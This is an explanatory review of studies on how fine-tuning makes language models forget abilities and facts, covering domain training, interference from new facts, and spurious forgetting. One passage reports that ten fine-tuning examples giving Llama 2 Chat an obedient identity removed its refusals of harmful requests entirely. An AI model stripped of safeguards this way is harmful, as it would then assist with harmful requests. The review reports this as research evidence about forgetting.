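Many of Harmon's comparisons start with a model that has only been pre-trained. Customers usually start with a chat model, which already follows instructions and so has less to gain from fine-tuning and more to lose. Thede and colleagues studied this case with CapTrack. They took seven chat models of 4 to 80 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and trained them for legal or medical work. The supervised training made one pass through 60,000 examples, half of them from the target field.

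Scores fell by an average of 12.7% after supervised fine-tuning. They fell by only 2.4% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that works directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The two methods had used different data, so Thede and colleagues repeated the preference training under matched conditions, and the fall was still only 2.7%. (These are percentage changes in scores across many abilities, so they aren't comparable with Harmon's counts of lost questions.)

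The choice of model family mattered a great deal. After supervised training on legal data, the average changes were:

| Ability | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering the relevant points | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of formatting, such as lists and tables | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |

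Knowledge and skills fell by 4.3% in the Llama models and 11.3% in the Gemma models, mostly because of losses in mathematics and code, while the Qwen models stayed stable. Performance in other languages dropped in both the Qwen and Llama models, by as much as 29.4% for Llama, but hardly changed in Gemma.

These results differ most visibly from Harmon's in mathematics. Pre-trained models improved at mathematics when developers fine-tuned them to follow instructions and reason. Chat models that could already do both lost some mathematical ability when fine-tuned on law. Whether fine-tuning helps or harms a skill thus depends on what the model could already do and on whether the new data require that skill.

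### Do medical models hallucinate more?

Medicine seems to offer a direct test of whether specialist training makes a model less reliable. In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared seven general models with four medical ones. The median share of answers without hallucinations was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones.

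The medical models weren't compared with the models they were built from, so even a gap of 25 percentage points doesn't show that medical fine-tuning caused the errors. The medical and general models could also differ in size, age and original training. A medical model built on a weak foundation could do worse than a strong general model and still be better than the model it came from. To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, researchers would have to test each medical model and its own starting model on the same medical questions.

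Thede and colleagues did compare each model with its own starting point. In both medical and legal training, supervised fine-tuning did the most harm and preference training did much less. But they tested general abilities, not whether the models made more mistakes about medicine. The legal models declined only slightly on tests of whether models keep to the evidence and avoid common falsehoods. The matched comparisons are therefore evidence that supervised medical training harms general abilities, but not that it reduces reliability by anywhere near 25 points.

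### Why the early experiments looked worse

Luo and colleagues taught their models one task after another, much as McCloskey and Cohen did with a small network in 1989. Developers rarely train commercial models this way. They usually mix many tasks and subjects in one dataset, so legal questions, for example, alternate with conversation, arithmetic and code. Harmon and colleagues found far less forgetting in widely used models than earlier researchers had reported. They take this as a sign that artificial task sequences differ in important ways from ordinary practice.

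Some of their own results suggest that models forget less when the fine-tuning data is broader. OpenThinker3 and Nemotron Code Reasoning both started from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Instruct and had extensive reasoning training. OpenThinker3, which trained on a broad mix of subjects, forgot 8.4% of the questions, while Nemotron, which trained on code, forgot 17.7%. This isn't a controlled experiment, because the two developers' methods differed in other ways, and some of Nemotron's losses were answers in the wrong format.

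Selection probably contributes as well. A developer that ruins a model in training will usually discard it, try again, and publish only the successful attempt. Harmon's figures are therefore a good guide to how much published models forget. They are a less reliable guide to the risk for a hospital or law firm that fine-tunes a model once, on its own documents, without a large team to notice problems.

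The CapTrack results also suggest that artificial task sequences don't explain all of the forgetting. Thede and colleagues used recent models and a mixture that was half general data, and they still found an average decline of 12.7%. The two teams' results differ partly because shorter answers and fewer bullet points lower a CapTrack score but don't affect a multiple-choice test. Neither team trained the same model both on a sequence of narrow tasks and on a broad mixture, which would show how much the order and breadth of the data matter.

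### Do larger models forget more or less?

Luo and colleagues found that larger models forgot more. The relative fall in MMLU scores, averaged over the five stages of training, rose from 9.5% for the 1.1-billion-parameter BLOOMZ model to 18.4% for the 7.1-billion-parameter one. They suggest that larger models lost more because they started out better.

The smallest model started at 27.2% on MMLU, so it could lose only about 8% of that score before reaching the 25% expected from guessing. The largest started at 33.1% and could lose 24%. Because larger models can lose a greater share of their scores, this measure will tend to show more forgetting in them, even if every model loses all its knowledge.

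Reading comprehension is a fairer test, because even the smallest model began well above chance. After correcting for guessing, the smallest model lost about 81% of the answers it knew over the full sequence and the largest lost about 66%, although larger models again appear to forget more in the raw scores. Luo's data are therefore compatible with larger models keeping a greater share of their abilities.

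In Harmon's results, which cover a wider range of sizes, larger models also forgot less. In instruction tuning, the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters forgot 8.5% of the questions and the one with 32 billion forgot 6.7%. The gap is wider as a share of the questions each model answered correctly before tuning, about 17% against 9%, because the larger model started with far more correct answers. For the s1.1 models, which had brief reasoning training, forgetting fell from 7.7% at 7 billion parameters to 3.9% at 32 billion.

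The trend with model size isn't uniform. In Harmon's "knowledge" category, instruction tuning made the Qwen2.5 models forget the answers to 6.8% of the questions at 3 billion parameters, 23.4% at 14 billion and 15.3% at 32 billion. Continued pre-training on code produced about the same overall forgetting at every size. Thede and colleagues found no consistent effect of size across their seven models, although the smaller ones lost more accuracy in citing sources.

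Kalajdzievski's scaling law describes how forgetting changes with the number of weights trained in a single 7-billion-parameter model. It sometimes comes up in this dispute but doesn't bear on it, because the size of the model never changes.

The evidence suggests that larger models tend to lose a smaller share of their knowledge, at least up to 32 billion parameters. They can still lose more answers in total because they start with more, and their size doesn't guarantee that they will keep any particular ability.

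### Evidence from much larger models

Developers' own reports offer some evidence from beyond that range. Harmon and colleagues cite one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose model with 67 billion parameters became worse at completing sentences after instruction tuning. A more detailed case is Thomson, a model that the information company Thomson Reuters built from Qwen3.5-397B, an open model with 397 billion parameters. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe the process. The team first changed the model's values, mainly its treatment of politically contested subjects, which produced an intermediate model called Snowdon. They then continued pre-training on 200 billion tokens of mostly professional and general text, and finished with preference training and reinforcement learning. The scores, in percent, changed as follows:

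| Test | Original Qwen | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge and reasoning) | 88.1 | 87.0 | 87.8 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | 54.1 | 49.9 | 54.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 24.8 | 24.2 | 28.5 |
| GDPval (professional tasks) | 89.4 | 91.8 | 93.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 91.4 | 92.4 | 89.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 54.0 | 47.7 | 48.3 |

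Thomson kept or improved most of the original model's scores. Its clearest loss was on Terminal-Bench, where it dropped 5.7 points, or about five of the 89 tasks. That alone would be weak evidence, but the average over two coding tests also fell, from 43.9% to 39.9%, and a smaller Thomson model with 35 billion parameters lost 4.7 points on Terminal-Bench.

Snowdon had already lost 6.3 points on Terminal-Bench before it read any of the 200 billion tokens, and the later stages recovered only 0.6. It also lost 4.2 points on short factual questions, but the later stages restored them. In legal research reports, the score for whether the cited sources supported the claims fell from 0.85 to 0.71 and then recovered to 0.83. A developer that tested only the first and last models would have missed both temporary losses.

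Thomson shows that a team can retrain a very large model without severely damaging it, but it doesn't show that such models resist forgetting on their own. Chen and colleagues skipped a separate supervised fine-tuning stage because they had found that it quickly eroded general abilities, even with varied data. Continued pre-training did enough harm that they had to blend the new weights with the earlier model's. They also ran CapTrack throughout development, so they could correct some losses before the final tests.

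The report comes from Thomson's developer, and three of CapTrack's four authors, Lukas Thede, Stefan Winzeck and Jonathan Richard Schwarz, also worked on the model. The report gives scores but doesn't count lost and gained answers, so Thomson could have lost many more answers than its net drop of 0.3 points on MMLU-Pro suggests. Because the original Qwen model is open, outsiders could count the lost answers if they also had access to Thomson. They couldn't do this for most closed commercial models, because the companies don't release the versions from before fine-tuning.

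## Why can teaching a model new facts make it wrong about old ones?

Training a model on facts it doesn't know can make it wrong about facts it does know, even when the new facts are true and contradict nothing it learned before. For example, a model that learns where a village in Minnesota is may then give the wrong answer about who founded a church in California, though the two facts are unrelated. Several researchers, including John Schulman in a 2023 talk, had suspected that such training teaches a model to make things up. Later experiments confirmed that the training causes errors about known facts, but suggest a different main cause.

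### Slow learning, late damage

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on sets of 6,142 questions, varying the share that the model could not answer before fine-tuning from none to all. They identified these questions with SLiCK, which involves asking the model each question many times. They then tested each tuned model on questions about other people, places and works, so it had to rely on what it learned in pre-training.

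The model learned the unfamiliar facts much more slowly than the familiar ones. Its test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it could answer most of the familiar training questions but few of the unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar facts had done little or no harm by then, since removing them from the training set hardly changed the accuracy.

Accuracy fell as training continued and the model learned the new facts. After 50 passes through the training data, a model trained only on unfamiliar facts had learned every example, and its accuracy on the whole test had dropped from 37.5% to 25.8%. On HighlyKnown questions, which the original model had answered correctly with every prompt, its accuracy had dropped from 95.6% to 55.8%.

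A simple equation captured most of the pattern:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of familiar and unfamiliar examples the model has learned to answer so far. If half the training set is unfamiliar, learning that half should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. In the run with that mixture, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8%.

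The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy, but it describes a correlation, and a model that has learned more unfamiliar facts has also trained for longer. The length of training can't be the main cause of the decline, though, because accuracy barely fell during equally long training on familiar facts alone.

Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that weren't in the training set. After learning the locations of unfamiliar places, for example, a model became worse at naming the founders of organisations. Accuracy fell by as much as 6 points on such questions, compared with 14 on the kinds in the training set. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned to give answers with no basis in its knowledge. Consistent with this, when they replaced the unfamiliar answers with "I don't know", long training no longer made the model's remaining answers less accurate.

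### Overconfidence about strangers

PaLM 2-S was trained on a vast amount of text, so researchers could not be sure exactly which facts it had learned. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training a small model of 44 million parameters from scratch on invented biographies. The standard version covered 64,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. No attribute could be worked out from the others.

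To detect overconfidence, they compared the model with an ideal guesser that uses only how common each birthplace or employer is, with no information about individuals. No model can do better than this guesser on people who weren't in its training data, so a model that does worse must be giving too much probability to wrong answers.

Early in training, the model did about as well as the guesser on everyone. Once it began to learn facts about the people in its training data, it also became overconfident about people who weren't in the data, though less confident than it was about those who were. This happened before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can't be the only cause of confident guesses.

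Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on biographies of new people. Its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones, and dropped further when there were more new people. Mixing old biographies into the new data reduced the final loss but didn't prevent the initial drop. Fine-tuning on people from the original data didn't cause a collapse. When the model trained further on people it had rarely seen, its accuracy on them rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

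The damage came early in this experiment but late in PaLM 2-S. This may be partly because Zucchet and colleagues mostly tracked the probability the model gave the right answer, which can fall a long way before another answer becomes more likely. The model still gave some correct answers even when it was doing no better than the guesser by this measure.

Zucchet and colleagues concluded that new facts mainly corrupt the associations stored in the feed-forward layers. They found that the model's attention patterns, which determine what information it carries from one word to another, hardly changed during fine-tuning. A much simpler network with no attention layers, trained on 8,192 arbitrary pairs and then on new ones, also lost its old pairs in much the same way.

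### Practised facts survive better

Fine-tuning is much less likely to make a model wrong about an old fact if that fact is also in the fine-tuning data. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) studied this in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* using the Gene Ontology, a catalogue that gives each term a code ("nucleus" is GO:0005634). They used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the codes for 400 terms and held back another 400.

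Before training, the model knew only 43 of the 800 codes, 22 of which were in the training half. In tests after each of 20 training passes, it got 24 of those 43 wrong at least once. Known codes in the training half had about a tenth of the others' risk of being answered wrongly (hazard ratio 0.10, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.32).

The sample is small, and some of the 24 codes may have been wrong at one test and right again at the next, so the model may have lost fewer than 24 by the end. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also found no sign that codes the model answered more reliably at the start were less likely to go wrong later. But their estimate is too imprecise to settle this, with a confidence interval running from about a sixth to more than four times the risk.

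### Separating new facts from fine-tuning

Kaplan and colleagues designed an experiment to measure three things at once: whether a model is learning to answer in the required format, whether it is learning new facts, and whether it is keeping old ones. They used questions about the countries of places, the capitals of countries, and the languages and origins of creative works, and sorted them into three groups:

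| Group | Did the model know the answers? | Were they in the training data? | What the group measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known (8,000) | Yes | Yes | Learning the format |
| Unknown (8,000) | No | Yes | Learning new facts |
| Held-out | Yes | No | Keeping old facts |

The main model was Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. It learned the format in the first pass or two, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it then learned the new facts, that accuracy fell to 78%. The fall stopped when the model had finished learning them.

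Kaplan and colleagues repeated the training without the unknown facts. The model learned the format just as well and scored 95.8% on the held-out facts, so fine-tuning alone hadn't caused the loss. Intermediate cases fit the same pattern. When the researchers updated only some of the feed-forward weights, the model learned 24% of the new facts and scored 88% on the held-out facts. Models of 7 and 8 billion parameters from two families lost 11 to 12 points when they learned new facts.

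Accuracy fell more on facts the model knew less reliably. On the held-out facts, all of which the 1.5-billion-parameter model had consistently got right, its accuracy ended 13 points lower than before fine-tuning. On facts it had got right with some prompts but not others, accuracy fell by 21 points, from 64% to 43%.

Training on familiar facts can also do some harm. When the model trained only on facts it knew well, its accuracy on the ones it barely knew dropped from about 16% to below 5%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training on easy facts may make a model worse at the less direct retrieval that hard ones need. Models can also get worse at recalling well-known facts. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-7B only on half-known facts. Afterward, 27,282 of the 34,426 facts it had fully known were still fully known. Some of the rest had changed category by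 chance, since retesting an unchanged model also moves facts between categories.

### Three explanations and a test

Learned guessing is one of three main explanations for why new facts do this damage. Supervised fine-tuning rewards the model for answering every training question, whether or not it has the knowledge. The model may then start guessing at questions it could have answered properly. If so, unfamiliar facts on any subject should do similar harm.

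Another possible explanation is limited capacity. A model has a finite number of weights, so once it is nearly full, new facts might push out old ones. In that case, the damage should grow with the number of new facts and affect old facts of all kinds.

The third is interference. A network represents similar things in similar ways, so a change to its answer for one town may also change its answers for other towns. If this is right, the damage will depend on how closely the new subjects resemble the old ones.

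To test these predictions, Kaplan and colleagues used one question, "Which country is X located in?", and changed only the kind of name used for X. Some were invented place names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The researchers assigned each name a real country at random and taught the model between a thousand and a million of these facts.

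The model learned all the new facts in every case. Its score on the held-out facts fell by 39 points after training on a million invented place names, but never by more than 4 after training on the identifiers, even a million of them.

The model stored a million new facts about identifiers and kept nearly all its old ones, which is evidence against the idea that models forget old facts because they run out of capacity. But it had about 1,500 weights for each new fact, so the experiment may not have come close to filling that capacity. Capacity could still matter for a smaller model or a much larger set of facts.

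The result also counts against the simple version of the learned-guessing explanation. Training with either kind of name taught the model to answer questions about places it had never encountered, so in both cases it should have learned to guess. But the model might have learned to guess only when given a strange identifier, and answered normally when given the name of a real city.

Kaplan and colleagues therefore made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each invented place name with pieces of identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's internal representation of each kind resembled its representations of real cities. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Then they taught the model 10,000 facts of each kind:

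| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Invented place, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Invented place, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Invented place | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The more a kind of name resembled real cities, the more damage it did. The similarities existed before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can't have caused them. However, a habit of guessing that spreads to similar-looking names could produce the same order, so the result doesn't rule out every form of learned guessing.

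Replacing the real countries used as answers in the million-fact experiment with invented countries or random labels made almost no difference. With every type of answer, the model lost 38 to 41 points when the facts were about place-like names and about 4 when they were about identifiers.

Changes in the model's representations also fit interference. While the model learned the question format, its representations of the held-out places shifted by about 5% in cosine distance. With identifiers the shift stopped there, but with invented places it continued to about 11%. The old and new places moved apart rather than merging, which suggests that the model shifted its representation of Milan while learning to tell it from Bergadena.

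### How similar facts can overwrite each other

Kaplan and colleagues explain the role of similarity with a simplified model of storage called an associative memory. It represents each subject $x$ by a list of numbers $k_x$, called its key, and each possible answer $y$ by another list, $u_y$. To store the fact that Milan is in Italy, it multiplies the two lists to make a grid of numbers, $u_{\text{Italy}}k_{\text{Milan}}^\top$. The whole memory is the sum of these grids, where $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$:

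$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^\top$$

To look up a subject, the memory multiplies $W$ by the subject's key and gives each answer a score:

$$s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$$

The memory returns the answer with the highest score. Every stored fact contributes to every lookup, in proportion to how much its key overlaps with the key of the subject being looked up. If all keys have length 1, Milan's overlap with itself is 1, and its overlap with a completely unrelated subject is 0. If no two subjects overlapped, the memory would work like a lookup table.

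Now suppose a training step teaches the memory a new fact, with subject $x_j$ and answer $a_j$. With the usual loss, the derivative for each answer's score is the probability that the model currently gives that answer, minus 1 if the answer is the correct one. A small step against this gradient changes the memory by

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_{a_j} - \bar u_j)\,k_{x_j}^\top, \qquad \bar u_j = \sum_y p_y(x_j)\,u_y$$

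where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u_j$ is the average of all the answers, weighted by their current probabilities. The change has the same form as a stored fact, an answer multiplied by a key. Fine-tuning therefore adds new facts to the grid that already holds the old ones.

The effect on an old subject $x_h$ follows by looking it up in the changed memory. Its score for answer $y$ changes by

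$$\Delta s_y(x_h) = \underbrace{\eta\,u_y^\top(u_{a_j}-\bar u_j)}_{\text{answers}}\;\times\;\underbrace{k_{x_j}^\top k_{x_h}}_{\text{overlap }\rho_{jh}}$$

The first factor depends on the answers and on how far the model still is from learning the new fact. The second depends only on how much the two subjects overlap. Ren's formula for the side effects of a training step also multiplies a gap between prediction and target by a similarity between examples.

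A toy example with invented numbers shows how much the overlap can matter. When the model looks up Milan, Italy leads Greece by 2. The new facts all have "Greece" as their answer and none mentions Milan, but each reduces Italy's lead by 0.1 times the overlap between its subject and Milan. If the new subjects are invented towns with an overlap of 0.7, each fact reduces the lead by 0.07, and the 29th puts Greece ahead. If they are identifiers with an overlap of 0.05, each fact reduces the lead by only 0.005, so erasing it takes 400 facts.

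In the experiments, the new facts had many different countries as answers. Their pushes towards Greece, Peru and Japan partly cancel out, so the total effect behaves more like a random walk than a steady march. Kaplan and colleagues show that its variance has an upper limit proportional to $\eta^2 S_h/d$, where $d$ is the length of the keys and $S_h$ adds up the squared overlaps of all $M$ new facts:

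$$S_h = \sum_{j=1}^{M}\rho_{jh}^2 = M \times \text{average squared overlap}$$

The chance of forgetting then depends roughly on how the correct answer's original lead, $m_h$ (2 in the toy case), compares with the typical size of these random pushes:

$$r_h = \frac{m_h}{\eta}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{S_h}}$$

Forgetting is more likely when this ratio is smaller, so the risk rises with more new facts, greater overlap or a higher learning rate, and falls with a larger lead. This could explain why half-known facts suffered more, since their correct answers probably had smaller leads. It also fits the way the damage levelled off, because once the model has learned a new fact, $u_{a_j}-\bar u_j$ is close to zero and further training on that fact hardly changes the memory.

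### Where the account falls short

For a fixed number of new facts, the account correctly ranks the four kinds of name by the damage they do, but it doesn't predict the size of that damage. The toy case gave the identifiers an overlap of 0.05 with real cities, but their measured similarity was 0.45. With an overlap of 0.45, Greece would overtake Italy after 45 facts, not many more than the 29 needed for invented towns. Yet in the experiment, the invented towns did five times as much damage as the identifiers.

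The mismatch is clearer when the number of facts also varies. Using the measured similarity as the overlap gives an $S_h$ of at least 200,000 for a million identifiers (a million times 0.45 squared). Ten thousand invented towns can't give more than 10,000, even if they overlap perfectly with real cities. The formula would therefore predict more forgetting from the million identifiers, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, while the ten thousand towns caused a drop of 10.3.

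One possible reason is that the model's representations of all names share a large common component, which raises every similarity without making particular places easier to confuse. The effective overlap between an identifier and Milan might then be much closer to 0.05 than to 0.45. Testing the sizes the formula predicts would require a measure that removes this common component.

The derivation also treats the keys as fixed, although the representations of the held-out places moved during training. It assumes that each new fact has an answer shared by no other fact, new or old, whereas the experiment reused the same countries. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications and use the formula only to predict which conditions will cause more forgetting.

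The evidence from invented names is also narrow, because it comes from one type of question and a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Gekhman and colleagues deliberately avoided invented subjects because most new facts in practice are about subjects the model has already encountered, such as the birthplace of a politician it can otherwise describe. A new fact about a familiar person might interfere mainly with other facts about that person, and the experiment with invented places couldn't test this.

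### What remains of learned guessing

Learning the locations of places can make a model worse at naming founders, which similarity between names doesn't easily explain. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) offer evidence in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* that the model also learns a worse way of answering.

The researchers invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university, and taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts for 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about people it knew. In four other runs, they replaced all the questions about one attribute with questions about people it didn't know. All the test questions were about known people who weren't in the fine-tuning data.

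Accuracy on the affected attribute fell by more than half. For example, the model answered 54.9% of birth-year questions correctly after training on familiar people, but 25.2% when the birth years in its training data were those of unfamiliar people. Accuracy on the other three attributes fell by about 1.5 points on average. On real questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, accuracy fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%.

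These runs made only three passes through the data, and the model learned most of the unfamiliar facts only in much longer runs of 20 passes. So it became much worse at answering before it had learned most of them. Interference can begin with the first training step, but the number of unfamiliar facts alone doesn't explain the harm. A few unfamiliar facts about an attribute did little harm if the training data also included familiar facts about it. When Dang and colleagues removed the familiar facts, the same few unfamiliar ones did severe harm.

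The model may get old facts wrong because it gives less attention to the name of the person in the question. As the share of unfamiliar facts rose, the model gave the name less weight when it produced an answer, and its accuracy fell. It then has to rely more on the rest of the question, which may suggest a plausible birth year but can't identify the right one. When Dang and colleagues added a penalty for changes in the output of the attention layers, the model lost much less accuracy on the affected attribute and on the Wikidata questions.

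Zucchet and colleagues, by contrast, found that attention hardly changed. The results may differ because they fine-tuned their model on biographies like those in pre-training, whereas Dang and colleagues trained theirs to answer questions. New facts can damage old ones even in the simple network without attention, so the damage doesn't require a change in attention, though attention may still contribute in larger models.

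The wording of the question also affects how far the damage spreads. Dang and colleagues taught the model to reason about unfamiliar people, then tested it on reworded questions about familiar ones. The loss was nearly three times as large when the wording was close to that of the training questions as when it was very different. Similarity in meaning made little difference. For instance, asking if a birth year is even is close in wording to asking if it is odd, though the correct answers are opposite. Interference between similar inputs could therefore extend to whole questions, which may help explain why the model got worse at questions about founders after training on locations.

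Given these results, the model may still learn a limited form of guessing, in which it answers certain kinds of question with less regard to whom or what they are about. It doesn't seem to learn to guess in general, since training on a million unfamiliar identifiers did little harm to its answers about real places. The "I don't know" experiment can't distinguish limited guessing from interference, because replacing the unfamiliar answers removes both the reward for guessing and the new facts that could interfere with old ones.

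The best evidence that the model learned a way of answering comes from changing the order of training. Dang and colleagues trained the model on unfamiliar facts and finished with familiar ones, which made up 20% of the data. Its accuracy on the invented people returned almost to the level it reached with familiar facts alone. Accuracy recovered less when they shuffled the same examples together. The final set also helped the model recover answers about an attribute that the set didn't cover.

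## Is the lost knowledge erased or only harder to reach?

When a fine-tuned model gets a question wrong that it used to get right, the fact may be gone from its weights or only harder to reach. If the fact is still there, rewording the question or briefly training the model on other material may bring back the correct answer. Neither step should recover an erased fact, because neither supplies the answer.

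If a fine-tuned model gives a correct answer that it couldn't have guessed or taken from the prompt, the information must still have been in its weights. If every attempt fails, the evidence is weaker, because the fact may be gone or nobody may have found the right prompt yet.

### Correct answers that look wrong

Sometimes the model still gives the right answer and the scoring software misses it, as with the code-trained models that put their answers inside programs. Harmon and colleagues found that adding a few solved examples to the prompt reduced the problem. The examples showed the model how to answer but didn't give it the answer, so the model must already have known it. Harmon and colleagues didn't count these failures, so their work doesn't show how much of the measured forgetting was real.

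They also list an earlier study with similar findings. In *Interpretable Catastrophic Forgetting of LLM Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models on TRACE, a series of eight varied tasks, and attributed the falling scores mainly to a loss of instruction-following ability.

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, recovered abilities that fine-tuning seemed to have removed. They did it by changing the prompts so that they looked less like the fine-tuning data. On their account, as Harmon and colleagues summarise it, fine-tuning skews the model's implicit guess about which task a prompt calls for and leaves the abilities themselves in place. One way to write this idea is as a weighted average over the possible tasks $t$:

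$$p(\text{correct}\mid\text{prompt}) = \sum_t p(t\mid\text{prompt})\;p(\text{correct}\mid t,\text{prompt})$$

Suppose a model answers a trivia question correctly 95% of the time when it treats the question as trivia, and 5% of the time when it treats it as a request for code. If it originally gives the trivia reading a weight of 0.9, its accuracy is 86%. Fine-tuning on code might cut that weight to 0.2, which lowers its accuracy to 23% even though its knowledge of trivia is unchanged. A prompt that looks nothing like the coding data might then raise the weight to 0.8 and the accuracy to 77%.

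This explanation works best for whole abilities. A model could keep the ability to answer trivia questions and still lose particular facts, so testing for lost facts requires questions whose answers the model can't infer.

### Spurious forgetting

Zheng, Cai and colleagues ran such a test in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025). They trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes, such as birthday, university and employer. They then taught it to answer questions about half of these people, which it learned to do almost perfectly. Finally, they fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people.

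Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. At 48 questions a step, the model had been trained on at most 7,200 (6%) of the 120,000 new questions by then. So little training seems unlikely to have erased hundreds of thousands of facts.

Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model from different points in training. They retrained each copy with a single pass through half of the old questions, then tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and a copy from the end of training scored 96%. Without this retraining, the final model answered only 11% of the old questions correctly. The retraining questions contained almost no information about the test answers, because the researchers had chosen nearly all the attributes independently. The model must therefore have kept most of the answers.

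They call this spurious forgetting, meaning that performance falls without a matching loss of knowledge. In their account, a model needs both the knowledge and task alignment, the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task. The first steps of the new training mostly undid the alignment the model had learned for the old questions.

Zheng and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why the knowledge could survive. Suppose a layer with weights $W$ turns inputs $X$ into outputs $Y = WX$, and training adds $\Delta W$ to the weights. If the columns of $\Delta W$ are all perpendicular to those of $W$, then $W^\top \Delta W = 0$, and the change in the output is perpendicular to the old output:

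$$Y^\top \Delta Y = X^\top W^\top \Delta W X = 0$$

Suppose a layer's output before fine-tuning was an arrow pointing three units east, and fine-tuning adds four units north. The new arrow points mostly north, so later layers may process it incorrectly, but its eastward part is still three units long. Canceling the northward part restores the original arrow exactly.

In the experiment, later training steps did move the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, but mainly in the lowest layers. The proof covers a simplified network without the non-linear steps of a real language model. The proof therefore shows how knowledge could survive a large change in output, but the evidence that it did survive comes from the retraining test.

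The location of the damage is less clear. Zheng and colleagues trace it to the lowest layers, which process the text first. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) proposes instead that fine-tuning disrupts the first few tokens of an answer, and that retraining only the output layers can repair the damage.

Zheng and colleagues saw similar recoveries in ordinary chat models. When they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on the eight TRACE tasks in order, its accuracy on an earlier task sometimes dropped to zero and then rebounded as it trained on later ones. In another experiment, training Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity cut its safety score on harmful requests from 100% to zero. Training it on ten refusals of other harmful requests then raised the score to about 99%.

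The second result is weaker evidence that something had survived. A birthday is hard to guess, but ten examples might be enough to teach a model from scratch to refuse. A model that refused every request would also get a perfect score on this test.

### Signs of real loss

The retraining test didn't recover everything. Recovered accuracy was nearly 100% after the first 150 steps, then fell to 96% as the model learned about the new people. This is consistent with the model losing a little knowledge outright and losing access to much more. Zheng and colleagues also suspect that learning the new facts caused a late rise in the model's error on the old questions.

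A change of format can't easily explain the interference that Kaplan and colleagues found between new facts and similar old ones. Their model had already learned the question format, and it kept answering the familiar questions in its training set while it lost other familiar facts. Learning invented place names also shifted its representations of old places. Zucchet and colleagues trained a small network on arbitrary pairs, all in one format, and it lost old pairs too.

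Even so, interference needn't erase a fact. In the associative memory that Kaplan and colleagues use to explain it, new facts add terms to a sum without removing the old ones, so the term that links Milan to Italy remains even when the memory returns Greece for Milan. Someone who knew exactly what training had added could subtract it and get Italy back. A user can't do that, and rewording the question will help only if it changes the model's representation of Milan enough to reduce its overlap with the new towns.

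A fact is therefore best described as "erased" only with respect to particular methods of recovering it. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that interference may damage a model's access to a fact rather than the fact itself. Even facts that developers deliberately remove from a model can remain recoverable.

### Facts that models store but don't produce

Models that nobody has just fine-tuned for a new purpose also fail to produce facts they have stored. The researchers behind *Inside-Out* measured this in three open chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, they collected up to 1,000 different answers from each model and paired every correct answer with every wrong one. Their measure of knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

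$$K = \frac{\text{pairs with the correct answer ranked higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer}}$$

They calculated $K$ from the probabilities the model gave to its answers, and again from a probe that reads the model's internal activity. One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The probabilities ranked three of these pairs correctly, while the probe ranked all eight correctly and put "Volvo Buses" first.

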